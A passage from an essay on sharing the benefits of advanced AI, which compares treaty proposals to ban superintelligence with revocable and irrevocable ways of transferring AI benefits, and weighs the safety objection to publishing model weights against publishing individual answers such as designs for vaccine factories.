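Some treaty drafts would avoid the problem by preventing anyone from building a superintelligent advisor. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban superintelligence and let only members own large numbers of AI chips or carry out certain supervised AI work. Its preamble aims to preserve access to the benefits of safer systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes keeping current, safe applications available under an agreement led by the United States and China, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. A promise to share today's AI should be more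 credible, because today's AI gives its holder less power over others. The ban itself would be harder to keep, since a state that broke it might gain the decisive lead that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Revocable access and transfers that cannot be undone

A recipient worried about a broken promise should prefer benefits that the holder cannot take back. These include published answers, trained engineers, money already paid, and model weights if the recipient has its own copy and enough chips to run it. The holder can still cut off online access to a model, rented computing power and future dividends.

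The safety objection to irrevocable transfer is that a mistake would be permanent. Dennis and colleagues warn that criminals or hostile governments might use widely distributed AI to develop biological weapons, and that the harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing. More developers at the frontier might also mean more pressure to skip safety tests. The safety objection seems decisive against publishing a superintelligent system's weights, unless someone finds safeguards that recipients cannot remove. If even one of 100 recipients removed the safeguards, the system might design weapons for anyone who asked. With revocable access, the holder can at least monitor how people use the system and stop serving those who misuse it.

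The objection is much weaker for most individual answers. Copying a malaria treatment, for example, does not give the recipient a general-purpose AI. A holder could therefore publish such answers permanently while keeping the advisor under supervision. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines technology transfer and redistribution with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

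Recipients could also ask for answers before they need them. A group of poorer countries might use its share of computing time to get designs for vaccine factories, hardier crops and cheaper power stations, and keep copies at home. Roche similarly donated Tamiflu before the 2009 pandemic, when nobody yet had a strong reason to withhold it. The stored designs would not cover a virus that had yet to appear, but they would leave the recipients less dependent on the holder when one did.

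Someone would still have to decide which answers were safe to publish. The holder has the expertise, but it also has a reason to call an answer dangerous when it just wants to keep the profits. A similar dispute arose in the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1947, when one commissioner opposed radioisotope exports that his colleagues considered safe. An independent panel would be more trustworthy, particularly if it included experts from recipient countries. But its members would have to see an answer to judge it, and a holder that feared leaks might refuse to show them the most important ones.
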